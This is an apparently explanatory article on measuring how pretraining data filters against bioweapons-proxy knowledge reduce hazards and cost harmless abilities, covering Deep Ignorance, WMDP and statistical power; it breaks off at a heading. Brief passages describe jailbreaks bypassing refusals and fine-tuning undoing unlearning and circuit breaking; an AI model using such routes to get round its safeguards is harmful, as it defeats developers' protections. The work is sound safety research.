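# Measuring what pretraining data filters remove and what they cost

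## How a data filter works and how its effects are isolated

Pretraining is the first stage of building a large language model. Developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or a fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, of which there are often many billions. The text is divided into documents, such as web pages, scientific papers, forum threads or files of computer code. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage, and text collected from the whole web includes text on weapons.

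A pretraining data filter deletes text on a dangerous subject, the target domain, before training begins. Researchers want to measure the filter's hazard reduction, which is the fall in the model's ability to help cause serious harm, and its collateral loss, which is the harmless ability the model lacks because of the filter. They look for collateral loss mainly in adjacent domains, such as general biology when the target is bioweapons. Both are differences between the filtered model and the model that would have existed without the filter, so researchers cannot measure either by testing the filtered model alone.

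### Why filter at all

Developers filter data before a long and expensive training run, so correcting a mistake can require a new run. Filtering also withholds knowledge from both vaccine researchers and attackers. It is easier to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers who serve the model from their own computers can also screen its inputs and outputs. But as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, these methods restrict only the outputs and leave the capability intact. A user can still reach the knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal.

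Unlearning applies further training after pretraining to remove or block knowledge the model already has. But Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite many results in which a few steps of fine-tuning (a short additional round of training) restored the knowledge. An attacker may not need dangerous text to do this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid it.

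This weakness matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Anyone can retrain such a model, no company controls access to it, and nobody can recall the copies. This makes a model that never learned the material appealing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the research group's plain-language account of the study it led under the same name, explains that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), whose method adds active suppression on top of a filter, also describes filtering as substantially more durable than unlearning.

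### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter uses a classifier, a program (usually a small model) that scores how likely each document is to belong to the target domain. The developer chooses a threshold and deletes every document that scores above it.

Some of those deletions will be wrong, and some target documents will survive. Precision is the share of the deleted documents that really belong to the target domain. Recall is the share of all target documents that the filter deletes. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. To compare classifiers with a single number, researchers often use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

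F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but a developer doesn't have to. A filter with low precision removes harmless text, which can weaken the model's harmless abilities, while one with low recall leaves dangerous text in the training data. A developer worried about pandemics may accept losing a good deal of harmless text to remove more of the dangerous text.

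### The two-stage filter of *Deep Ignorance*

Several large developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data for safety, but according to EleutherAI, none had described how they filtered it, how much they removed or how this affected capabilities when *Deep Ignorance* appeared in 2025. *Deep Ignorance*, revised in 2026, reports all three for its own filter.

The filter targets "biothreat proxy knowledge", which is safe enough to publish but close to what someone making bioweapons would need. O'Brien and colleagues took the definition from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers in the target domain and 66,360 on general biology.

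The filter's first stage is a keyword blocklist. The team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text from 15,231 of the target papers. In a second pass, the same model checked whether each term on its own related to biological risk. The researchers then kept only the 6,178 terms for which at least 40% of occurrences in the labelled biology papers came from the target papers. A document that contains fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This stage comes first because string matching runs on ordinary processors and takes very little compute.

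The blocklist misses few of the documents it targets but also flags many others. On a test set of labelled papers, its recall was 98% and its precision 58%, for an F1 of 0.73. When the team added web documents to the test, precision fell to 44%. Precision is low because the list includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

Documents with two or more blocked terms can go on to the second stage, a ModernBERT-Large classifier that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The original labelled papers were nearly all scientific articles, and a classifier trained only on those might miss the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam. So the researchers used a language model to rewrite papers in such forms, and they added web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the filter deletes the whole document if any chunk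 scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold this low, the filter keeps a document at this stage only if the classifier rates it as almost certainly harmless.

The models were trained in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on another 50 billion tokens in an "annealing" phase, which mixed web text with a larger share of academic and instructional material. The main experiments used two filter settings. The Strong Filter uses only the blocklist in both phases. The Weak Filter uses only the blocklist in the first phase and adds the classifier for annealing. The team also trained a version with a much milder filter, which used both the blocklist and the classifier throughout, with a threshold of 0.5.

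| Setting | Documents removed, first phase | Documents removed, annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Filter | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 9.36% (blocklist only) |
| Weak Filter | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 4.96% (both stages) |
| Both stages, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The last row indicates how coarse the blocklist is. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have cleared about eight of every nine web documents that the blocklist caught. The study's best-known results therefore come from models whose training data was missing a lot of harmless text as well as the target text.

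Applying both stages to all the data took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. Roughly half of that went into generating synthetic documents to train the classifier. Running the classifier over both bodies of text took only about 0.25% of training compute. The Weak Filter, which does not run the classifier on data from the first phase, took 0.61%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the share may fall further for larger models, which seems right because the compute needed for labels and classifier training does not grow with the model.

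### Paired runs

A filtered model may do badly on a virology test because of the filter, or because it is too small or was trained too briefly to do well on any data. To isolate the filter's effect, we need to estimate how the same model would have scored if it had been trained without the filter.

The only direct way to measure a filter's effects is to train one model with the filter and another without it, so researchers train pairs of models that are otherwise alike. In *Deep Ignorance*, every model has 6.9 billion parameters and trains on 550 billion tokens with the same training settings. EleutherAI argues that this consistency permits causal claims about the filter.

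Without a second, unfiltered training run, the size of a filter's effect remains unknown. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Later work showed that fine-tuning on the missing genomes can improve some of the model's dual-use abilities, those with both beneficial and harmful applications. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. The gain from fine-tuning shows that the model could still improve, but it doesn't measure how much the filter had limited it.

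Training runs on identical data produce slightly different models because the initial parameters and the order of the documents are random. In a small experiment on children's stories, with models of 26 million parameters, Roland and colleagues accounted for this by training every version three times and reporting confidence intervals. Repeating runs is hard at 6.9 billion parameters, where one run used 128 high-end processors for about five days, and *Deep Ignorance* has only one model per filter setting. A gap of one percentage point between two of its models is therefore weak evidence that the difference in filtering caused it.

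The other precaution is to control for format. Scientific papers differ from web pages in layout and style as well as content, and a model that has seen no papers may predict them badly because of their format alone. When Roland and colleagues withheld papers on subjects such as virology and nuclear physics, they kept general scientific papers in every model's training data and processed them in the same way, so that a difference in scores would reflect the subject matter.

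### What takes the place of the deleted text

If a filter deletes a twelfth of the documents, the filtered model must either train on less text or train on something else in their place. Less text is the worst choice for a measurement, because a model that sees fewer tokens tends to do worse at everything, and that drop would be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues mostly replaced the deleted text by repeating data. Their filtered models went through the remaining data slightly more than once, so that they trained on 550 billion tokens, as the unfiltered model did. If the deleted documents were of average length, about 42 billion tokens in the first phase were repeats. This is probably not very harmful, but a model learns less from repeated text than from new text, so the repetition may make the filter seem to reduce performance slightly more than it does.

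Starting with a larger pool of text avoids the repetition. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers built the filtered dataset from a larger initial collection, so that it contained as many examples as the unfiltered one. The text that replaced the removed examples was a sample of everything that passed the filter, however, so chemistry and biology presumably make up a smaller share of the filtered dataset than of the unfiltered one.

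Filling the gap with general text can even make a filter look beneficial. To filter out medicine, Glarou and Jaggi deleted the highest-scoring documents until they had removed a fifth of all tokens. They trained models on the filtered and unfiltered data for the same number of steps, then compared their cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, in units called nats. On text of the kind that survives the filter, the filtered models had lower loss at all four sizes, by 0.02 to 0.03 nats, probably because they trained on this kind of text during the steps that the unfiltered models used for medicine. A developer with a fixed training budget does benefit, but the gain comes from reallocating training, and removing almost any large subject would produce it.

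Researchers can also replace the deleted documents with text on topics close to the target. For the annealing phase of the Weak Filter, O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. Kyle O'Brien, the study's first author, says that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology prevents most of the loss in adjacent subjects. The published scores are consistent with this. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the Strong Filter model 43.2% and the Weak Filter model 44.8%. But the Weak Filter also deleted only about half as many annealing documents as the Strong Filter, and none of the released models separates the effect of the milder deletion from that of the replacement. His claim is plausible, but testing it would require a pair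 of runs that differ only in the replacement.

These designs suit different questions. A developer deciding whether to filter wants to know the best achievable result, so adding biology text is fair. A researcher who wants to know what the deleted text itself contributed has to hold the rest of the data fixed, because adding biology text would be a second intervention. Two studies can report different collateral losses for the same filter just because they replaced the deleted text differently.

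### Why an accurate classifier can make a poor filter

Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods and found that the classifier with the best test score did not make the best filter.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test classifiers on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The harmless documents were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without the usual refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, was the best classifier on this test, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94.

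Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole pretraining corpus, so the researchers scanned everything with the small classifier and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. They then pretrained models on the filtered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score on weapons-related questions, and at the chosen threshold it reduced the margin over guessing by a third. With Sonnet added, the score was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's.

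Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test (a distribution shift), so a high test score may not carry over to them. And harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the distinction from labelled examples. The test may also have favored the highest-scoring classifier, since the same model wrote the documents and judged them. Moreover, Sonnet never filtered the corpus alone. If a document was removed only when the second step confirmed the first step's verdict, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the second step could only return documents to the training data. So the experiment shows that a high F1 score did not guarantee a useful addition to the filter, but it does not show that the better classifier was the worse filter.

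Rathi and Radford found that better classifiers did make better filters, in contrast to Anthropic's result. They built a series of classifiers of increasing accuracy, set each threshold to remove exactly 20% of all tokens, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the rest. The results probably differ because every filter in this comparison removed the same amount and the test documents came from the corpus being filtered. F1 seems to predict filter quality fairly well under those conditions but poorly when the test documents are artificial.

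A classifier can be trusted only so far, because it recognises text about the target domain, while the developer wants to remove text that teaches the target capability. The two kinds of text overlap a great deal, but Rathi and Radford note that some influential passages do not appear to contain any target knowledge, and the usual labels would not mark them.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

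All the filters described so far keep or delete whole documents, a choice that Rathi and Radford question. They used medicine as a stand-in for the target domain and biology as the adjacent domain to protect, because their models, which range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, are too small to show dangerous capabilities.

Medical text is scattered widely. Only about 23% of the documents in the corpus of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes a large amount of harmless text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps. For example, one page in the corpus is about a hydroponic farm and mentions foodborne illness in passing. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, whereas a token filter can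 remove only the phrase about illness.

The experiments used two methods to filter medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but gives the model no training signal for predicting them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical words it reads as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

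Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering did less damage to biology prediction than document filtering did for the same damage to medical prediction. The token classifier had a lower F1 score than the document classifier (0.894 against 0.941), but these scores measure performance on different tasks, so they can't be used to compare the resulting filters.

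Masking also simplifies the measurement, because the text stays in place and nothing has to replace it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, used masking in paired training runs, many of them with models of chess games. They withheld the training signal for moves made in reply to a check and compared models at equal loss on everything else, instead of at equal numbers of tokens. Keeping only 10% of that signal delayed the skill in their small models, which reached a given level of competence only after their general loss had fallen by a further 0.40 nats. Withholding the signal for an equal density of randomly chosen moves caused no delay, so the delay came from which moves they withheld and not from training on less. When both methods left the same share of the signal, deleting whole games that contained a check caused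 78–87% as much delay as masking, so the result carries over fairly well, at least in chess, to filters that remove entire documents.

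## Measuring the loss of harmless abilities

How much collateral loss researchers find depends on which abilities they test. A model that never read about dangerous viruses should still write computer code as well as the unfiltered model does, but it may struggle to explain how a vaccine works. Tests can be sorted by their distance from the target domain. The most distant ones cover unrelated abilities, such as common sense, programming or law. Closer ones cover the adjacent domain, such as how vaccines work. The border between the adjacent domain and the target is disputed, because the same facts there have both harmless and dangerous uses. How a virus enters a cell, for example, matters both to someone designing a drug and to someone designing a weapon.

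### Unrelated subjects and the adjacent domain

O'Brien and colleagues measured unrelated abilities with 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects and three other benchmarks. PIQA tests knowledge of how everyday objects behave. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage. For the adjacent domain, biology, they used MMLU's high-school and college questions. They found no apparent net loss outside biology.

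Averages over such tests can mislead. The Weak Filter model averaged 57.9% on MMLU and the three other benchmarks, against 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.2% for the Weak Filter model and 59.0% for the unfiltered model. LAMBADA has little to do with biology, and its scores are sensitive to the mix of training text. Some extra training on exam questions raised both models' LAMBADA scores by 8 to 10 points.

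The Strong Filter model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model. The four subjects that O'Brien and colleagues treated as biological make up only 5–7% of MMLU, depending on whether one counts questions or subjects. Scores in these four would have had to fall by at least 24 points to cause the whole drop, but the unfiltered model's overall score is only 20 points above guessing. So either the filter also lowered scores in the other 53 subjects, several of which are medical, or part of the drop is chance variation between training runs.

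In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues used MMLU's chemistry and biology questions to test knowledge adjacent to the filtered material, because an overly aggressive filter against weapons text would probably damage these subjects first. They tested unrelated abilities with prose, code, mathematics and MMLU as a whole. When they varied the filter's threshold, they found that aggressive filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they report no significant drop on any harmless test. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. Deleting text about weapons is unlikely to improve a model's mathematics, so these swings show roughly how much a score can move by chance.

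Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the pretraining data, then tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on three groups of MMLU questions: biology, other science and engineering subjects, and all remaining subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no effect on the other two groups. More aggressive filters, which they tested on smaller models, lowered performance in all three groups.

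All three studies are consistent with filters reducing harmless abilities most when they are close to the filter's target, and less when they are further from it. Most MMLU questions are far from any weapons-related target, so even a large loss in biology barely changes the overall score, which makes that score a poor measure of collateral loss.

### The disputed border

Researchers disagree about how to classify virology. O'Brien and colleagues left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of their biology test because they overlap with WMDP, their test of hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford counted both subjects as part of the knowledge they wanted to remove. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes marking dangerous passages in the training data instead of deleting them, treats virology as useful knowledge that the model should keep. Losing all knowledge of virology would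 therefore not register as collateral loss in the first study, and would count as a success in the second and a failure in the third.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) moved the boundary further in *Beyond Data Filtering*, making biology itself the target for removal in models trained on Wikipedia. They measured the loss on biology-adjacent subjects separately from the loss on general knowledge. Removing a biology article was the aim in this experiment, but would count as a loss of harmless ability in another.

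Tests for collateral damage can reasonably leave out subjects that border on the dangerous one. A filter against bioweapons knowledge is supposed to remove some virology, and counting that as damage would penalise the filter for working. But many vaccine researchers, doctors and students need this knowledge, and tests that exclude virology don't measure their loss.

The loss of a harmless ability may even appear as a benefit. One of WMDP's sample questions is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapy relies on these vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. If a filtered model can no longer answer this question, its WMDP score falls, and O'Brien and colleagues count the fall as a success.

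The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* suggests other subjects to test. Its terms include "memory b cells", "immunosuppressive therapies", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories use to copy DNA. The Strong Filter uses only the blocklist, so it probably removes a good deal of ordinary text on immunology, haematology and laboratory practice, and high-school biology questions cover little of this material.

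Glarou and Jaggi sorted documents into medicine, veterinary medicine, molecular biology, organismal biology and everything else, and targeted only medicine for removal. They counted human virology and immunology as medicine, but not epidemiology or public health. When they set the filter to catch 99% of medical documents, its precision was 0.45, so more than half of the documents it deleted were not medical by this definition.

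It would be better to report border subjects separately, counting them as neither a loss nor a benefit, and let readers decide how much knowledge of virology they would give up. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so anyone can test them on the missing virology and genetics questions.

### How the loss falls with distance

Glarou and Jaggi give the most detailed figures on distance. They gave each model questions without answer options and measured its cross-entropy loss on each correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. This measure is more sensitive than accuracy in small models, whose multiple-choice scores can stay close to chance. The table shows how much the loss rose, in nats, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The general column covers the MMLU subjects outside biology and medicine.

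| Parameters | Filter | Medicine | Biology | General | Biology ÷ medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 113 million | Token | 2.39 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 224 million | Document | 1.24 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| 224 million | Token | 2.47 | 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 521 million | Document | 1.37 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 521 million | Token | 2.61 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
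| 1,030 million | Document | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 1,030 million | Token | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

A rise of x nats in loss multiplies the typical probability the model gives each correct token by e^(−x). In the largest model, document filtering therefore cut this probability by 72% in medicine, 36% in biology and 3% in general subjects. Token filtering cut it by 95%, 64% and 11%. The drop in biology is substantial in both cases, and a test of general subjects alone would have missed most of it.

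The general figures are too small to interpret individually. Document filtering appears to have helped the 224-million-parameter model by 0.10 nats and harmed the largest by 0.03, and there is no obvious reason for the effect to change sign. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and averaged these figures over four checkpoints (copies of the model saved during the last tenth of training). With the final checkpoint alone, the general loss at 521 million parameters is 0.06 instead of 0.01.

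At every size, the biology loss was about a quarter to a third of the medical loss, and the ratio was almost the same for both filters. Token filtering removed much more medicine, and roughly proportionally more biology. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's result in favour of token filtering, because they compared filters at equal medical loss. Here the token filter was far stronger, and the ratio may change as a filter gets stronger.

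A nat of loss doesn't mean the same thing on the medical and biology tests, so these figures don't show that the models lost a third as much biology as medicine. The medical figure averages four benchmarks, one of which has answers that can run to more than a thousand words, while the biology figure comes from a single set of exam questions. The ratio also isn't fixed by the overlap between the two subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to the document filter in their largest model, the medical loss rose to 4.09 and the biology loss only to 0.59, a ratio of 0.14.

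The measured damage also depends on the kind of text used for testing. In the 113-million-parameter models, document filtering raised the loss on abstracts of biology preprints 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as it raised the loss on medical papers from PubMed. On running text, the filter therefore damaged biology more than medicine, its target. One likely reason is the filter's low precision, since many of the non-medical documents it deleted were probably about biology. Medical papers may also contain a lot of general scientific prose that the filtered models can still predict.

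### The precedent of toxicity filters

Developers filtered pretraining data for insults, slurs and sexual content before they filtered it for weapons knowledge, and researchers found that these earlier filters caused unintended losses that average scores had hidden. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large web corpus whose creators had deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist. The blocklist had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups, much of it inoffensive. A page about gay rights, for instance, could contain a blocked word without being obscene.

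Two other studies from 2021 measured the effect on models. Albert Xu and colleagues found that several methods of making a model less toxic raised its loss more on African American English than on white-aligned English, and more on text that mentions minority groups than on text that doesn't. Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind filtered the training data itself, which lowered automatic toxicity scores but made the model worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

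These researchers found the damage because they split the harmless text by who wrote it and whom it was about. The equivalent for a weapons filter is to split biology text by field. Glarou and Jaggi took a similar approach, dividing biology preprints into eight medically adjacent subjects, such as immunology and microbiology, and 18 others. Adding suppression to the filter raised the loss more on the adjacent subjects than on the others at every model size.

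In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models pretrained on data filtered for toxicity produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. This loss matters because websites use language models to moderate comments.

Rathi and Radford checked whether filtering medicine had a similar effect. A simple classifier on the models' internal activity could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one. Distinguishing neurology from infectious disease was harder. Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, but the models with token filtering did not. A knowledge test would have missed this loss, because the ability to answer harmless requests suffered only after further training.

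### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, usually less than 5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues report no significant drop, they mean that any drop they saw was within the range expected from chance. That range is wider for tests with fewer questions, so on a small enough test even a severe loss is not significant.

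MMLU's high-school and college biology tests, which O'Brien and colleagues and Glarou and Jaggi both used, contain 454 questions in total. Suppose a model answers 60% of them correctly. If we treat the questions as a random sample of all the biology questions one might ask, the standard error of the score is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 454) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

If two models have similar scores, each with a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(2.3² + 2.3²), or about 3.3 points. An observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 6.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

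A true loss of 6.4 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance would often make the observed difference smaller. Statisticians therefore ask about power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, gives the usual formula for the smallest true difference that a comparison detects 80% of the time:

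minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √n

Here n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on each question. For our 454 questions, the result is 9.1 points. A filter that lowers the true biology score by four points would show no significant drop on such a test about three times out of four.

A paired comparison does better. Both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends using this overlap, which makes a comparison more precise without any new data:

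variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

When answers are scored as right or wrong, only the questions that exactly one model gets right add to the noise. The table assumes there are few of these, and the shares of 20% and 10% are illustrative.

| Comparison on 454 questions | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | Detected 80% of the time |
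|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.3 points | 6.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Paired, one model right on 20% | 2.1 points | 4.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Paired, one model right on 10% | 1.5 points | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |

In the 20% case, pairing helps as much as having 2.4 times as many questions. To pair results, researchers only need to keep each model's answer to every question, instead of just the two averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends sampling several answers to each question. In one of his examples, sampling ten answers instead of one reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repeated sampling doesn't help with tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers, because the result is the same every time.

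Even with pairing, 454 questions are too few to detect a small loss. To detect a two-point loss 80% of the time, we would need about 9,400 questions without pairing, or about 3,900 with pairing if exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes calculating the required number of questions for each comparison, and notes that it grows when researchers correct for making many comparisons. This correction matters for filter studies, which often compare several filters on several tests at several thresholds.

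### Noise from the training run

These calculations cover only the variation from the choice of questions. They leave out differences between training runs, which pairing the questions cannot remove. The models in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that these differences matter. A model with the two-stage filter in both training phases lost less web text than the Weak Filter model but scored 0.9 points lower on MMLU, so the amount of deleted text can't explain the lower score.

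The measured loss from the same filter also varies between evaluations. In the main comparison, the Weak Filter model scored 0.1 points below the unfiltered model on MMLU. In the experiment with extra exam training, the unfiltered model started at 45.7% and the Weak Filter model at 44.7%, an apparent loss of 1.0 points.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared eight pretraining runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between runs, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial parameters differed, although HellaSwag was relatively stable. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of a slightly larger model that shared the first 90% of their training and had MMLU scores of 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3%. Because the runs shared so much training, their similar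 scores are weak evidence about how much runs that differ from the start would vary.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error from the choice of questions. The experiment used fine-tuning, so the ratio may differ for pretraining. Still, error bars that account only for the choice of questions are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

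Chen and colleagues give their WMDP scores with an error of ±0.4 points but do not explain what it covers. It almost certainly leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because their model's score of 33.7% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions would have a standard error of 1.3 points from that source alone.

The most direct way to tell a filter's effect from variation between training runs is to train the unfiltered model twice. The difference between the two copies shows how large a gap can arise without any filter. The extra run is expensive, but the same pair can be used to judge every filter tested at that model size.

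### Showing that a loss is small

To claim that a filter is harmless, a developer needs evidence that the loss is small, and failing to find a significant drop is not enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about compression, which shrinks a finished model and can also remove abilities. It recommends equivalence testing, which assumes a meaningful loss unless the data show that any loss is small.

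The researcher first declares a margin, the largest acceptable difference between the models. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference that large, one for a loss and the other for a gain. The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin. For collateral loss, the test for a gain is optional, because it is not a problem if a filter improves a harmless ability such as general biology.

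This standard is hard to meet with only 454 biology questions. Suppose the filtered and unfiltered models get the same score, but on 20% of the questions one is right and the other is wrong. The 90% confidence interval for the difference in their scores would still extend 3.5 points on either side of zero, so we could not rule out a three-point loss. Ruling out a one-point loss would take about 5,400 questions.

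The result of an equivalence test also depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of models with different internal designs. With a margin of 0.02 in loss, five pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten did. It also found a significant difference of 0.013 between two runs of one design that differed only in their random seed. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing such results could get almost any verdict, so researchers have to choose it beforehand and justify it, for example as the smallest difference that users would notice.

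Researchers have run an equivalence test on filtered protein models, but the best-known claims about language models rest on weaker evidence. O'Brien and colleagues observed no degradation in unrelated abilities, and Chen and colleagues found no significant drop. Both results make a large loss in unrelated abilities unlikely, but neither rules out a loss of a few points in biology, where a loss is most likely.

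### Abilities that exam questions do not cover

Nearly all the tests described so far consist of short questions with known answers. They measure whether a model can recall facts and apply them in a single step. A biologist who uses a model for research wants other help, such as a critique of an experimental design or an explanation of why a procedure failed. O'Brien and colleagues could not easily have tested these abilities, because their models were not trained as assistants and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may have unpredictable effects that standard benchmarks do not capture.

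Some specialist abilities depend heavily on training text. *TheBioCollection* (2026) describes a large biology corpus and tests a model before and after training on a mix of that corpus and general text. The model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.62 on predicting the products of chemical reactions, and from 0.20 to 0.52 on reconstructing and designing molecules. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the corpus, because the later model also had more training overall. But gains this large suggest that a filter could seriously damage such abilities if it removed the text they depend on, and a school biology exam would detect little of the damage.

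Long tasks pose a further problem, because small losses can accumulate. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 82% of the time. If a filter lowers its reliability to 98% per step, it completes the task only 67% of the time. A loss of one point per step, which a test with 454 questions would usually miss, thus lowers the completion rate by 15 points. Mistakes matter less in real tasks when the model can notice and correct them, so measuring the effect requires paired runs of models capable enough to attempt such tasks.

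## Measuring dangerous knowledge through stand-in tests

Researchers can measure collateral loss with a published biology exam, but hazard reduction has no public equivalent. A direct test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would have to contain the dangerous information. Some developers run such tests in private, but outsiders can't check the results or use the questions to compare filters. Most filter studies therefore rely on proxy tests such as WMDP, whose questions are safe to publish.

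Researchers also use proxies because their models are small. If an unfiltered model already scores at chance, such as 25% on a test with four options, the test can't show a reduction from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models just long enough for the unfiltered one to pass 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and they included extra scientific text partly to raise that score. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small for dangerous subjects, but even medicine was too hard until they switched from ordinary web pages to educational ones.

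### The design of WMDP

For *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote four-option questions that come close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. Some questions cover precursors, such as research on making known pathogens more transmissible, which is a step towards designing new ones. Others cover neighbours, such as chemistry topics just short of what Li, Pan and colleagues considered too sensitive to print. The rest cover components. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can test knowledge of one part without describing the whole.

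At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question was too sensitive to release, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export rules. The work cost over $200,000.

The released version of WMDP has 3,668 questions, according to Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in a UK government collection of tests for language models. Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives an older total of 4,157, which still circulates. Filter studies mostly use the biology questions, known as WMDP-Bio.

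Li and colleagues based the biology questions on the stages of developing a weapon, from the first idea through design, construction and testing. They considered the release of a pandemic pathogen too sensitive, so they added nothing on it beyond what the questions on historical attacks already covered. Any public proxy has similar gaps where the knowledge is most dangerous.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A filter's developer relies on the first claim, so it matters what else can affect a score.

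### When format looks like knowledge

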